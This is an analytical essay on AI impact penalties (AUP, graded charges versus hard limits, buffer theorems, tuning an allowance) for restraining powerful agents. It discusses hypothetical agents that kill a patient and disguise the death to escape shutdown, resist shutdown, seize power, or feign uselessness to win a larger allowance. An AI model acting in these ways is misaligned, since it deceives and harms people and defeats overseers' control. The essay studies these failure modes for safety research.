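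Whether AUP would stop the assistant depends on whether it penalizes losses of ability as well as gains. Normally it penalizes both. With the numbers from the three squares, an assistant certain that people would switch it off for killing its patient would lose all its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, for a penalty of 1 / 0.5 = 2. That is more than it could earn, so it wouldn't kill the patient. But in the same exchange, Turner said that penalizing only gains should work just as well, and that version doesn't penalize the killing at all. The approval incentive wouldn't stop the assistant either, because a dead patient gives it a perfect score and it then loses nothing when people switch it off.

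Even the stricter version depends on the assistant expecting to be caught. If it can make the death look natural, people won't switch it off, so it keeps its abilities and incurs almost no penalty.

### Pursuing a goal without gaining power

Shah liked the conjecture more than any other part of Turner's argument, although he thought the reasoning for it was "certainly not ironclad". He had more serious doubts about building an agent on it. Turner wanted an agent that pursues its goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Shah said he didn't know what that meant, because pursuing a goal over time largely consists of making it easier to achieve later.

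Turner answered with a factory. A manager could tell Shah to make a lot of paperclips this month, and add that he will lose his job if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah could still plan ahead and deal with problems as they came up. Shah replied that this works only because the manager has named two forbidden things that everyone understands. He wasn't sure whether a number of other things would count as increasing capacity:

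- repairing machines that break
- buying another factory
- making the workers stay longer
- persuading other people to hand over their paperclips with propaganda
- changing the source of steel to get fewer defects

Turner called these good questions and said he still thought there was something in the idea, but he didn't have an answer. These plans matter for the gap between tuning the machines and taking over the world, because some are ordinary work, others could do considerable damage, and a measure may not clearly distinguish them.

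Shah also asked why limiting the agent's ability to achieve its goal should protect people's ability to achieve theirs. One possible reason is that both depend on how much power the agent has, so keeping the agent weak keeps people free to act. Shah didn't believe this would work unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing. Another objection was that a very strong optimizer that predicted everything perfectly would already know how much it was going to achieve, so its ability would never change and a penalty on changes would never apply. Turner suggested measuring power by the opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use in the same situation, though he admitted that this has strange edge cases.

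Shah's other complaint was that "don't gain power" is no better as an instruction than "be nice" or "do what I mean", which would also make AI safe if anyone could implement them. Turner thought power had an advantage because so many intuitions about it can be made mathematical. After further discussion in private, he described his claim as narrow. He believed the concept was correct, but thought this should make people only slightly more optimistic about actual formulas for superintelligent agents. He later wrote that he wasn't very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. If people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, the first person to set the allowance too high, or to remove the measure, "ends the game".

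### Whether agents would seek that much power

Thorstad questions the conjecture because he doubts that agents with imperfect goals would usually seek enough power to cause a catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: power may help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may therefore pursue power, and it may pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the third claim have to show that AI systems will care so little about such things that they would accept the end of human control to gain more power.

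An agent can have a slightly wrong goal without being misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe. An agent that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it probably won't conquer anyone to make them drink more. Thorstad doesn't think that today's evidence of badly specified goals shows misalignment on a catastrophic scale, and he notes that many of the examples come from very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a chat answer shows how the model talks about such a plan, not what an agent would do if its score depended on the plan.

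His main target is a set of theorems that Turner, Shah and three co-authors published in 2021. In the simplest example, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left or shut down for good. Each room contains several states that the agent can visit, shutdown is a single state, and every state has a reward. The theorems show that, among all the ways of reassigning those rewards to the states, more favour entering a room than shutting down. Turner and his co-authors conjectured from these results that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

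Thorstad makes three objections:

- **The theorems are about keeping options open.** This may explain why an agent would avoid shutdown, but the step from there to taking everyone's resources is only a conjecture. An agent that wanted to save whales would also be better off with more options.
- **The problem may be easy to fix.** Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can only do harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most rewards favour going there. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would treat Dreamland as just another kind of shutdown, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.
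- **Reassigned rewards may have nothing to do with the agent.** An agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and it tells us little about him that someone could swap the two values on paper. Training shapes an agent's values, and the theorems don't model training.

The third objection seems the most damaging, because an argument about "most goals" is incomplete without a reason to think designers will end up with a typical one. Even if the objection is right, designers could still end up with a typical goal through bad luck or carelessness.

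None of this undermines the claim that an agent which gains no power won't deliberately cause a catastrophe. But that protection is worth less if Thorstad is right that most misaligned agents would seek moderate amounts of power and do moderate damage. A limit aimed only at catastrophes would then rarely be needed, and it would not reduce the harm those agents would probably cause.

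## Graded penalties in place of a hard limit

If misaligned agents would mostly do moderate damage, their designers need a rule that discourages moderate as well as extreme impact. A graded penalty does this by subtracting λ = 1/R from the agent's score for every unit of measured impact, so the agent adds impact only while each extra unit raises its score before the penalty by more than λ.

### Where a flat charge stops the agent

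Take the agent whose score is √x / 10 at an impact of x, with catastrophe at 100 and a perfect impact measure. Under a hard limit of 90, it went to 90. Under a graded penalty, it maximizes

√x / 10 − λx

At an impact of x, one more unit adds about 1/(20√x) to the score and costs λ. The agent stops where the gain equals the cost, at

x = 1 / (400λ²)

| Charge λ | Impact the agent chooses | Score before the charge |
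|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 100 (catastrophe) | 1.00 |

A penalty of 0.01 keeps the agent far below the threshold, but the agent earns about half the score it would have earned at an impact of 90. Halving the penalty quadruples the impact, which is enough to cause the catastrophe in this example.

A penalty of about 0.0053, the shadow price of the hard limit of 90, would hold the agent at exactly 90. Lindner and colleagues describe λ in general as a Lagrange multiplier, meaning that an agent facing the penalty behaves as if it faced some hard limit. Designers who knew exactly how the agent's score grows with impact could therefore get the same plan from either rule, but they usually don't know this. A hard limit of 90 keeps the agent at or below 90 however its score grows with impact, while the effect of a penalty depends on that growth.

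The agent's impact can depend heavily on the size of the charge. If the score rose as x to the power 0.9 instead of as a square root, halving the charge would multiply the impact by 1,024. The extreme case is a score that rises in proportion to impact, such as u(x) = x/100, where every unit of impact adds 0.01. The agent then does nothing if the charge λ is above 0.01 and uses all the impact it can if λ is below 0.01. Lowering λ from 0.0101 to 0.0099 would take the agent from idleness to catastrophe, and no flat charge would make it settle at an intermediate impact such as 25 or 50.

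A constant penalty per unit of impact stops the agent short of the threshold when its gains from each additional unit shrink quickly. They probably do for a task that the agent can nearly finish. But an agent that builds new factories with the profits from its old ones may gain more from each additional unit, and the penalty then leaves it with a choice between no impact and as much as it can have.

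### When the agent moves to a bigger plan

Writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, Turner compared the two rules for an agent that chooses from any finite list of plans. Suppose plan B has more utility than plan A and at least as much impact. Under the graded penalty, the agent prefers B exactly when

R > (impact of B − impact of A) / (utility of B − utility of A)

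Comparing utility − impact/R for plans A and B gives the condition under which the agent switches from A to B, which TurnTrout calls the domination criterion. If λ = 1/R is the charge per unit of impact, the agent switches once λ drops below the extra utility that B offers per extra unit of impact.

He illustrates it with a person choosing an odd job. Pay plays the part of utility and hours play the part of impact.

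| Job | Pay | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mow the lawn | $20 | 1 |
| Deliver newspapers | $45 | 4 |
| Tend the garden | $15 | 1 |

The person never tends the garden, because mowing pays more for the same hour. Compared with mowing, delivering newspapers takes three more hours and pays $25 more, or about $8.33 an hour. The person should therefore deliver newspapers only if they value an hour at less than $8.33, mow if they value it at between $8.33 and $20, and stay at home if they value it at more than $20. The newspapers' average pay of $11.25 an hour is the wrong cutoff, because someone who values an hour at exactly that much gains $8.75 from mowing and nothing from delivering newspapers.

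TurnTrout proves that this always happens. Once the agent has taken the better deal, the larger one looks worse than it did at the start, because the agent now counts only what the larger deal adds. This helps impact limits, because when a harmless plan already earns a decent score, a catastrophic plan is harder to justify. All of its extra impact would gain the agent only the rest of the score.

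### Plans that a charge skips

Any plan that the agent chooses under some graded penalty is also its choice under some hard limit. Suppose a plan wins at some value of λ, and the hard limit is set equal to that plan's impact. If another plan within the limit had more utility, it would have beaten the first plan under the penalty too, because its impact would be no greater. The same holds for any problem of getting the most out of limited resources. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* describes charging for resources as "fail-safe", because any solution it finds is a true solution of the problem with limits. However, according to the same paper, the method may not find a solution to every such problem.

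Under both rules, the agent does nothing if R is small enough, and takes the highest-scoring plan, as an unrestricted agent would, if R is large enough. For the paperclip company, moving from cornering the steel and electricity to taking over the world's industry adds 0.15 units of utility and 91 units of impact, so under the graded penalty the agent makes that move once R passes about 607.

Between the extremes, a hard limit can select plans that no charge will ever select. Suppose the agent has four plans:

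- do nothing, with an impact of 0 and a utility of 0
- a small plan, with an impact of 10 and a utility of 0.3
- a large plan, with an impact of 90 and a utility of 0.5
- a catastrophe, with an impact of 100 and a utility of 1

A hard limit of 95 selects the large plan. The table gives each plan's score under the graded penalty.

| Charge λ | Do nothing | Small plan | Large plan | Catastrophe | The agent's choice |
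|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | −0.10 | −3.10 | −3.00 | do nothing |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.30 | −1.00 | small plan |
| 0.008 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.20 | small plan |
| 0.007 | 0 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.30 | catastrophe |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.80 | catastrophe |

The agent switches from the small plan to the catastrophe when λ drops below 0.7/90, or about 0.0078. It never chooses the large plan, because no λ makes that plan better than both alternatives. The large plan beats the small one only when λ is below 0.0025, since it adds 0.2 of utility for 80 more units of impact. It beats the catastrophe only when λ is above 0.05, since the catastrophe adds a further 0.5 of utility for 10 more units.

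If impact is plotted on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical, the straight line from the small plan to the catastrophe has a utility of about 0.92 at an impact of 90. No flat penalty rate will select a plan at 90 that falls below that line. This is a well-known effect in problems with several objectives, which mathematicians often combine into a weighted sum such as utility − λ × impact. *Convexlikeness and Supportedness in Quadratic Multiobjective Optimization* (Eichfelder, Kugelmann and Yildirim, 2026) explains that suitable weights recover the relevant points in convex settings, but generally not outside them. The square-root agent is a convex case, so every level of impact has a penalty rate that selects it.

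The designers may want the agent to pass up the large plan, since an impact of 90 could mean a ruined town. At any penalty rate between 0.0078 and 0.03, the agent chooses the small plan. Under the hard limit of 95, it would have chosen the large one.

The designers may find the small plan disappointing and lower the charge to get a better one. If they were raising a hard limit step by step, the agent would move from 10 to 90 before it could reach 100, and the town's ruin would at least be a warning. Under the charge, the agent goes straight from the small plan to the catastrophe. Without the small plan, it would go from doing nothing to the catastrophe at a charge of 0.01, and the designers would see no useful behaviour first.

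Armstrong and Levinstein worried about this in their original proposal. They imagined designers lowering μ for a million steps while the AI does nothing, then passing the whole safe range in the next step and reaching dangerous behaviour. They also thought there might be no safe range. If people notice that the AI has done anything at all, the news may spread and affect economic policy or the development of other AIs, so the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. Lindner and colleagues add that designers who lower λ in fixed-size steps may always skip the useful settings. Smaller steps would help if a safe range exists but is narrow. They wouldn't help find the plan at 90 in the example above, because no setting selects it.

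### Bounded scores and the ceiling they create

A graded penalty sets no explicit limit on impact, but it creates one if the agent's utility always lies between 0 and 1. Doing nothing has no impact, so it scores at least 0. If the penalty is λ per unit of impact, a plan with an impact greater than 1/λ has a penalty greater than 1. It therefore scores below 0 however well it serves the goal, and the agent will never choose it. When λ is 0.01, the limit is an impact of 100.

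Turner proved this for single actions under AUP in 2018, showing that the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty is above 1. His agent with three squares faced a penalty of 1.9, so it would have left its switch alone whatever its goal, as long as the score for that goal stayed between 0 and 1.

A good plan with little impact lowers the ceiling further. If the agent can already get a utility of u₀ for an impact of x₀, another plan can beat it only if its impact is below

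x₀ + (1 − u₀) / λ

The square-root agent with a charge of 0.01 has a plan with an impact of 25 and a utility of 0.50. Its ceiling is therefore 25 + 50 = 75, so it wouldn't choose a catastrophic plan with an impact of 100, even one with a perfect score.

Designers who are sure that no catastrophe has an impact below 100 can rule out every catastrophe by setting the penalty slightly above 0.01 per unit of impact, without knowing how the agent's score grows with impact. A hard limit can do the same, and it reduces usefulness much less. A hard limit of 99 would let both the square-root agent and the agent with u(x) = x/100 score about 0.99. With a penalty slightly above 0.01, the square-root agent scores just under 0.50 and the other does nothing.

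An agent could still come close to the ceiling. If its only plan besides doing nothing had a utility of 1 and an impact of 99, a penalty of 0.01 per unit of impact would leave the plan with a net utility of 0.01, and the agent would choose it.

If utility is unbounded, a graded penalty doesn't limit impact. Donald Hobson, commenting on TurnTrout's post, imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He guessed that it would involve taking over the universe, and he didn't want an AI to carry it out. A penalty of 0.01 per unit of impact subtracts only 10⁴⁸, which is negligible next to 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Hobson concluded that a constraint is better than a scaling factor. TurnTrout replied that utility in his setup lies between 0 and 1, so the case is covered by his theorem on buffers, which bounds how soon a catastrophe can become the best plan. He added that there are good theoretical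 reasons not to use constraints, but didn't list them in the reply. In the post, he says he prefers the graded rule because it captures diminishing returns and tends to put catastrophes at looser settings.

His reply answers Hobson's example, but how much protection the bound gives depends on where the designers set it. Suppose they want as many paperclips as possible, estimate that the universe could hold 10³⁰ of them, and divide the count by 10³⁰ so that the score lies between 0 and 1. A million paperclips then score 10⁻²⁴. Any penalty heavy enough to stop the agent from converting the universe far outweighs that score, so the agent does nothing. Despite the bound, it is as all-or-nothing as the agent with u(x) = x/100.

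The bound on utility works well when an ordinary plan can nearly reach it, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein asked for a goal of that kind. If the small plan in the four-plan example had a utility of 0.99 instead of 0.3, the catastrophe would add only 0.01 for its 90 extra units of impact. The agent would then choose the catastrophe only if the penalty per unit of impact fell below about 0.00011, instead of 0.0078, so the designers would have 70 times as much room for error.

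Naiff and Goel suggest the simpler aim of stopping the agent from taking high-impact actions whose value is low or highly uncertain. Hobson's plan would pass this test if the agent were confident in its estimate, because the plan's value on the proxy goal is enormous. The proxy goal overstates the plan's value, and any rule that trades impact against the proxy goal has the same error. Under a hard limit, a high score can't justify extra impact.

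### Charges that rise near the threshold

The penalty per unit of impact could start small and grow as the agent's total impact approaches dangerous levels. One simple way to do this is to make the total penalty proportional to the square of the impact, cx², instead of to the impact itself.

If c is 0.0002, the square-root agent and the agent with u(x) = x/100 both choose an impact of 25. The table shows what happens when the designers halve the penalty, compared with a flat penalty.

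| Agent's score | Halving a flat charge | Halving a squared charge |
|---|---|---|
| √x / 10 | from 25 to 100 | from 25 to about 40 |
| x/100 | from 0 to 100, if it passes 0.01 | from 25 to 50 |

The squared charge makes both agents much less sensitive to a mistake, and the second agent no longer has to choose between nothing and everything. In the four-plan example, it also widens the safe range. Under the flat charge, the agent chooses the small plan when λ is between 0.0078 and 0.03, a roughly fourfold range. Under the squared charge, it chooses the small plan when c is between about 0.00007 and 0.003, a roughly 42-fold range.

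Designers can go further and let the charge grow without limit near a chosen line. With a line at 90, they might subtract

k · x / (90 − x)

The agent can't reach 90 because the penalty becomes infinite there. With u(x) = x/100 and k = 0.1, it stops at 60. Each time the designers cut k to a quarter of its value, the agent's distance from 90 halves, so it stops at 75, then at 82.5. At k = 0.001, it stops at 87. As k approaches zero, the penalty turns into the hard limit, and the agent again ends up just below 90.

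A penalty that rises steeply enough with impact can recover plans that a linear penalty skips. Neussel and Stein show that changing an objective's scale can let a weighted sum reach new points. They also work out which changes keep every point that was already reachable, and stretching the impact scale more and more as impact grows is one such change. A penalty on the square of impact isn't steep enough to recover the large plan, but a penalty on its twelfth power would be.

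A penalty with two rates is easier to follow. Suppose the agent loses 0.001 per unit of impact up to 90 and 0.1 for every unit beyond it. The small plan then scores 0.29, the large plan 0.41 and the catastrophe −0.09, so the agent chooses the large plan. The penalty prevents the catastrophe, but the town is still ruined, as it would be under a hard limit of 95. This result depends on the low rate. If it had been 0.003, the small plan would have won with 0.27 against 0.23, and the higher rate would still have prevented the catastrophe.

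### When a charge beats a cap

A government that wants less pollution can tax it or cap it, and economists have studied the choice for decades. Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* compares the two when the planner has to choose one and keep it for a while. If the planner knows everything, the choice makes no difference, because for every cap there is a price that produces the same outcome. But Weitzman noted that without the usual convexity assumptions, there may be no price that supports a given level of output. The large plan in the four-plan example is a case of this.

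The choice matters when the planner doesn't know exactly what it would cost firms to comply. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a cap is

Δ = σ² (C″ + B″) / (2C″²)

Weitzman writes about producing something good, such as clean air. For an AI, the good is the impact that the agent avoids having. Its cost is the score the agent gives up, and its benefit is the harm people avoid. σ² measures how wrong the designers tend to be about the agent's gain from one more unit of impact. C″ measures how fast that gain shrinks as impact grows. B″ is negative, and its size measures how fast the harm from each extra unit grows. A price is better when Δ is positive, that is, when the agent's gain from each extra unit shrinks faster than the harm from each extra unit grows.

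Suppose the designers want an impact of 50 and believe that one more unit is worth 0.010 − 0.0001x to the agent. A charge of 0.005 then puts it at 50. They are wrong, though, and every unit is worth 0.002 more than they thought, so the agent goes to 70. Whether that is a problem depends on the harm:

- If every unit does the same harm, worth 0.005, then 70 is the right level, and a cap at 50 would have wasted useful work.
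- If the harm per unit rises as fast as the agent's gains shrink, the right level is 60. The cap and the charge each miss it by 10, and Δ is zero.
- If the harm per unit shoots up just above 50, the charge has caused a disaster that the cap would have prevented.

A catastrophe threshold is the last of these cases. Weitzman gives milder examples, such as the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, or a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for the flights would be efficient, but too few planes might turn up. He thinks it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in such situations.

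Graded penalties also work badly when the agent's gain from each extra unit of impact barely shrinks as impact grows. If that gain were 0.0055 − 0.00001x at impact x, a penalty of 0.005 per unit would again put the agent at 50, but the same mistake of setting the penalty 0.002 too low would now send it to 250, far past the catastrophe at 100.

Weitzman adds two refinements that count further against charges for a powerful agent. First, caps gain more of an advantage if the planner is also unsure how quickly costs rise, and designers are unlikely to know this about an agent that can find plans they haven't thought of. Second, caps also gain when the costs and benefits of restraint are high at the same time. For an AI, this means that the plans that score highest on the proxy goal are also the most harmful, as one would expect if the agent scores well by taking things the goal leaves out. A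 charge then lets the agent have more impact just when impact does more damage.

Weitzman's analysis favours charges for harm that grows steadily with impact, and much sub-threshold harm may be like this. If each extra unit of diverted water or waste does about as much damage as the one before, there is no obvious level at which to set a limit, so it makes sense to charge for the damage. He also finds that charges do better as the number of independent producers grows, so they may suit many ordinary AI systems better than one very powerful one. His formula assumes that the planner's errors are fairly small and that smooth curves describe costs and benefits well near the target. Harm jumps abruptly at a catastrophe threshold, so the formula can only suggest whether a charge or a limit is better there.

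Since harm can rise steadily below the threshold and then jump at it, designers might want both a graded penalty and a hard limit. Weitzman left such schedules aside, including two-tier prices, because complicated instructions are harder to draw up and harder for people to follow. These difficulties matter much less for software. Suppose the agent with four plans faces a hard limit of 95 and a charge for each unit below it. It chooses the small plan for any charge between 0.0025 and 0.03, so the highest workable charge is 12 times the lowest, compared with about four times without the limit. If the charge is below 0.0025, the agent chooses the large plan and ruins the town, but the limit still prevents the catastrophe.

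## Safety margins and loosening the limit step by step

In the examples so far, the designers knew that catastrophe began at an impact of 100. Real designers wouldn't know at first whether an allowance of 95 would stop the agent from moving a chair or let it seize a continent. The usual proposal is to begin with an allowance so small that the agent does nothing, raise it a little at a time, and stop at the first setting where the agent is useful. If useful plans have a much lower measured impact than catastrophic ones, this leaves a safety margin between the final allowance and the catastrophe threshold.

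### One paperclip as the unit

Turner's 2018 proposal for AUP gives the allowance a scale. The designers build a small machine that makes one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal, and the agent estimates the measured impact of sending that signal. The estimate is the impact unit. The designers then pick a whole number N, and the agent scores each plan as

u − (sum of the penalties for the plan's actions) / (N × impact unit)

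When u is between 0 and 1, the ceiling on graded penalties keeps the agent from choosing any plan whose penalties total more than N units, so N is an allowance counted in paperclips. The agent with the three squares had an N of 1 and a unit of 0.5, so its allowance was 0.5.

An agent that could enlarge the unit would be allowed more impact. Turner therefore set a penalty of 1.01, more than the agent can ever gain, for any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. He also suggested taking the smallest non-zero estimate from about 50 similar actions, and then the smallest one ever calculated, because the unit only has to be at most the impact of a paperclip. If the unit is zero, every action gets the 1.01 penalty. The agent then stops, and the designers can take it offline.

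The agent also has to keep track of its past penalties. Suppose that pressing a button carries a penalty of 0.1 and the agent expects each press to add 0.5 to its score, but the button keeps failing. If past penalties didn't count against new plans, the agent could go on pressing forever. Turner's formula therefore subtracts them from the score of every plan that involves acting. The total resets to zero after a long period, which is 100 years in his example.

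An N that suits one agent is a poor guide for another. Suppose one small action raises an agent's ability to achieve some goal by 6 points and the next lowers it by 4. The penalties total 10, but the penalty for doing both in a single action would be 2. Giving an agent finer control over its movements can therefore make the same N stricter. A more capable agent can also do more with the same N. Turner thought an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware might make several times as many paperclips on an unchanged allowance. Designers who upgrade their agent should probably start again from a small N.

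### The buffer theorem

How far apart the useful and the catastrophic settings are is a separate question, and TurnTrout has a theorem about it. The agent maximizes utility − impact/R, where R plays the part of N × impact unit. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has no impact. The theorem needs four numbers:

- I_cat, a floor under the catastrophes: no catastrophic plan has a lower impact than this.
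- u_low, the lowest utility that the designers would find satisfactory.
- u_high, the top of the satisfactory range.
- I_sat, the highest impact of any plan in that range, leaving out plans that another plan beats on utility for no more impact.

Consider a plan at the top of the range. After the penalty it scores at least u_high − I_sat/R, which is more than u_low once R passes

R_sat = I_sat / (u_high − u_low)

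From then on, no plan below the satisfactory range can win. A catastrophe can't win until R passes I_cat, because before that its penalty is greater than 1. The buffer is the ratio between these two settings, and TurnTrout writes it as 1 + α:

1 + α = (I_cat / I_sat) × (u_high − u_low)

In TurnTrout's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of the reasonable plans, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in utility. This gives 1 + α = 10 × 0.3 = 3, so α = 2. Once R is high enough to guarantee a satisfactory plan, the designers could still triple it before a catastrophic plan could score highest.

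A refined version uses the fact that a catastrophe has to beat the satisfactory plan as well as doing nothing. Its extra impact is at least I_cat − I_sat, and the extra utility it offers is at most 1 − u_low, so it can't win until R passes

(I_cat − I_sat) / (1 − u_low)

If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, the buffer becomes (10 − 1) × 0.3 / 0.6 = 4.5. TurnTrout calls this "4.5-buffering", but by the post's definition 4.5 is 1 + α, so α is 3.5. An exercise in the same post uses the formula correctly. With a satisfactory range from 0.5 to 0.7 and the same factor of 10, the result is 9 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 3.6, and the post gives α as 2.6.

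The theorem also has a more serious gap. It asks only for at least one plan somewhere in the satisfactory range, while the argument for R_sat needs a plan at the top. Suppose the designers would accept anything from 0.4 to 0.7, and the agent has these plans:

| Plan | Utility | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Disappointing plan | 0.39 | 1 |
| Satisfactory plan | 0.41 | 10 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 100 |

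The factor is 10 and the range is 0.3 wide, so by the formula the agent should choose a satisfactory plan once R passes 33 and cause no catastrophe before R reaches 100. Instead, it keeps to the disappointing plan until R reaches about 162, then switches directly to the catastrophic one. The satisfactory plan adds only 0.02 of utility for 9 more units of impact, so it wouldn't beat the disappointing plan until R reached 450.

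Designers can close the gap by setting u_high to the utility of a plan they know the agent can find. This also strengthens the guarantee. If the agent has a plan with a utility of 0.7 and an impact of 10, a catastrophe with an impact of 100 can't score higher until R passes 90 / 0.3 = 300, which is nine times R_sat.

For a hard limit, the buffer is the ratio of the first catastrophe's impact to the first reasonable plan's, so a factor of 10 gives a tenfold buffer. Under either rule, the theorem guarantees no useful buffer if the factor is small. With a satisfactory range from 0.4 to 0.7, the refined buffer shrinks to 1 when the smallest catastrophe has only three times the impact of the reasonable plans.

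### Where to start and how far to step

A buffer is a ratio, so it doesn't show which values of R are safe. In TurnTrout's example, a team has proved that its agent has a buffer with α = 1 and plans to start at R = 1, raising R modestly until the results are good. But nothing shows that R = 1 is below the first catastrophe. If the impact measure gives a paperclip a value of one billionth, R = 1 allows a billion paperclips' worth of impact on the first day. TurnTrout recommends starting with R equal to the impact of one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time.

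Raising R by one paperclip at a time could be slow. If the first useful plan needs an R of a million paperclips, the designers would have to run the agent a million times. If the buffer is larger than 2, they can double R each time instead. Any setting that is too low for a useful plan is below R_sat, so doubling it gives an R below 2 × R_sat, which is still too low to allow a catastrophe. Twenty doublings take R from one paperclip to a million.

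The fixed-size steps that Lindner and colleagues warned about can skip the useful range. In the earlier four-plan example, the agent chose the small, useful plan when R was between about 33 and 129. Designers who start at R = 30 and add 100 go from an idle agent to a catastrophe in one step. Fixed steps in the charge λ = 1/R are riskier still, because they grow in relative terms as λ shrinks. A designer who lowers λ from 0.05 by another 0.05 removes the penalty. Halving λ repeatedly from 1 reaches the useful plan at the sixth step, when λ is about 0.016.

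So designers who know that they have a decent buffer can avoid this kind of jump. Their remaining worry is whether they have one.

### When the useful range is missing

A chaotic environment can eliminate the safety margin. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a world that reacts strongly to small disturbances, almost anything an agent does changes the future, including the weather. An agent that forecasts poorly wouldn't notice, but one with a powerful physics engine could foresee that crossing a room will alter next month's winds, and it would count that as impact. The designers then have to loosen the penalty until it allows the agent to cross a room, and the measure may then no longer separate a changed breeze from a hurricane. In that case, I_sat has risen almost to I_cat. On this account, the gap between the two could narrow as agents get better at prediction.

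Armstrong and Levinstein feared that there might be no safe range, so they proposed exempting the desired effect from the penalty rather than relying on tuning alone. Designers can do this because they usually know which good effect they want.

The simplest exemption covers the AI's message to its owners. The penalty then blocks every other way the AI could influence the world, but the message itself can still be dangerous. In an example of a more careful version, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is never turned on, a random choice replaces its advice. A year later, if the chosen stock has beaten all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The impact measure compares worlds with the AI on and off, but only those in which the owners make that announcement. A random choice succeeds one time in a thousand, so a successful tip is not a strange event even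 with the AI off. The measure therefore doesn't penalize the AI for giving a good tip, only for everything else it changes.

An exemption like this should widen the buffer, because it removes the intended effect from I_sat while leaving most of a catastrophe's impact in place. The designers have to specify the intended effect, but that is much easier than describing everything people value.

### Knowing when to stop

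Loosening the limit step by step protects people only if the designers stop loosening it. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, doubted that they would. Turner, who agreed, reported Demski's objection that the scheme is "just asking to be abused by greedy (human) reasoning".

The square-root agent shows why designers may be tempted to keep raising R. Its score doubles every time they double R, but the step from R = 100 to R = 200 takes its impact from 25 to the catastrophe at 100. Suppose the designers would have been satisfied with a score of 0.50 when they began. They have that at R = 100, but every doubling so far has doubled the score without causing a disaster, and the next one seems likely to do the same. That step causes the catastrophe, and it also adds more to the score than any earlier step. The earlier steps are little evidence that it is safe, because they left the agent far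 below the threshold.

The theorem's guarantee soon stops holding under this behaviour. With a threefold buffer, designers who double R at each step might stop anywhere up to 2 × R_sat, and one more doubling could take R past 3 × R_sat. If they raise R by 10% at a time, they can make ten further increases before the guarantee lapses. Smaller steps give them more chances to stop, but each step is easier to excuse.

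Turner later suggested why the last steps may be the most dangerous. He guessed that an agent could go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the most it could attain by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. If he is right, a satisfactory range that ends well below perfection is safer than one that designers keep extending upwards.

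It is also odd to loosen a penalty because the output is disappointing. Lindner and colleagues quote Turner and two co-authors as saying that λ loosely expresses how badly the designers think they may have specified the agent's goal. On that reading, the designers should lower λ when they learn that the goal is better specified than they feared. An idle agent shows only that useful plans are penalized too heavily at the current setting, not that the goal is any better.

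The agent could also exploit the procedure by pretending to be useless until the designers give it a larger allowance. Turner didn't expect this, because the agent would be helping a later version of itself have more impact, and he thought AUP would penalize any cooperation that the agent expected to increase its impact. The agent would therefore do its best within its small allowance. This argument depends on the agent recognizing that its own performance would lead to the extra impact, and on the penalty being accurate.

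Turner kept the procedure despite Demski's objection, because he saw no reliable way to find the lowest workable and safe level automatically without building in human values. With the alternative, a design with no setting to adjust, nobody would know beforehand how much impact the agent would tolerate. He also warned that designers can't know which new plans an allowance of N + 1 permits until they try it, so they should stop raising it as soon as the system is usefully intelligent.

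### What a margin buys below the threshold

A wider margin under a hard limit makes the agent's allowance smaller but doesn't stop the agent from using all of it. The table gives the scores of the two agents from earlier sections when catastrophe begins at 100 and each agent goes to its limit.

| Hard limit | Agent with score √x / 10 | Agent with score x/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
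| 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

If harm is proportional to impact, lowering the limit from 90 to 10 removes 89% of the harm. The second agent loses 89% of its score, and the square-root agent loses about two thirds. The river valley behaves like the second agent. With a limit of 1 unit of water instead of 3, the town keeps three quarters of its supply, and the factory gets a third as much extra water.

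The buffer theorem covers only catastrophes. Any plan with satisfactory utility counts as reasonable if it isn't catastrophic. The agent may also pick a plan whose utility is above the satisfactory range and whose impact exceeds I_sat. In the tenfold example, where the agent has a plan with a utility of 0.7 and an impact of 10, designers who double R stop below 67. The ceiling derived earlier for graded penalties then limits the agent's impact to 10 + 0.3 × 67, or about 30, which is three times the impact of the plan the designers had in mind and nearly a third of the way to catastrophe.

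An impact a third of the way to the end of human control could still be very harmful. To illustrate the scale, suppose that impact were proportional to the number of people a plan seriously harms, and that the threshold stood for all eight billion. An impact of 30 would then mean seriously harming 2.4 billion people. To protect a town of 50,000, the designers would need an allowance 160,000 times smaller than the threshold, which might rule out a lot of useful work.

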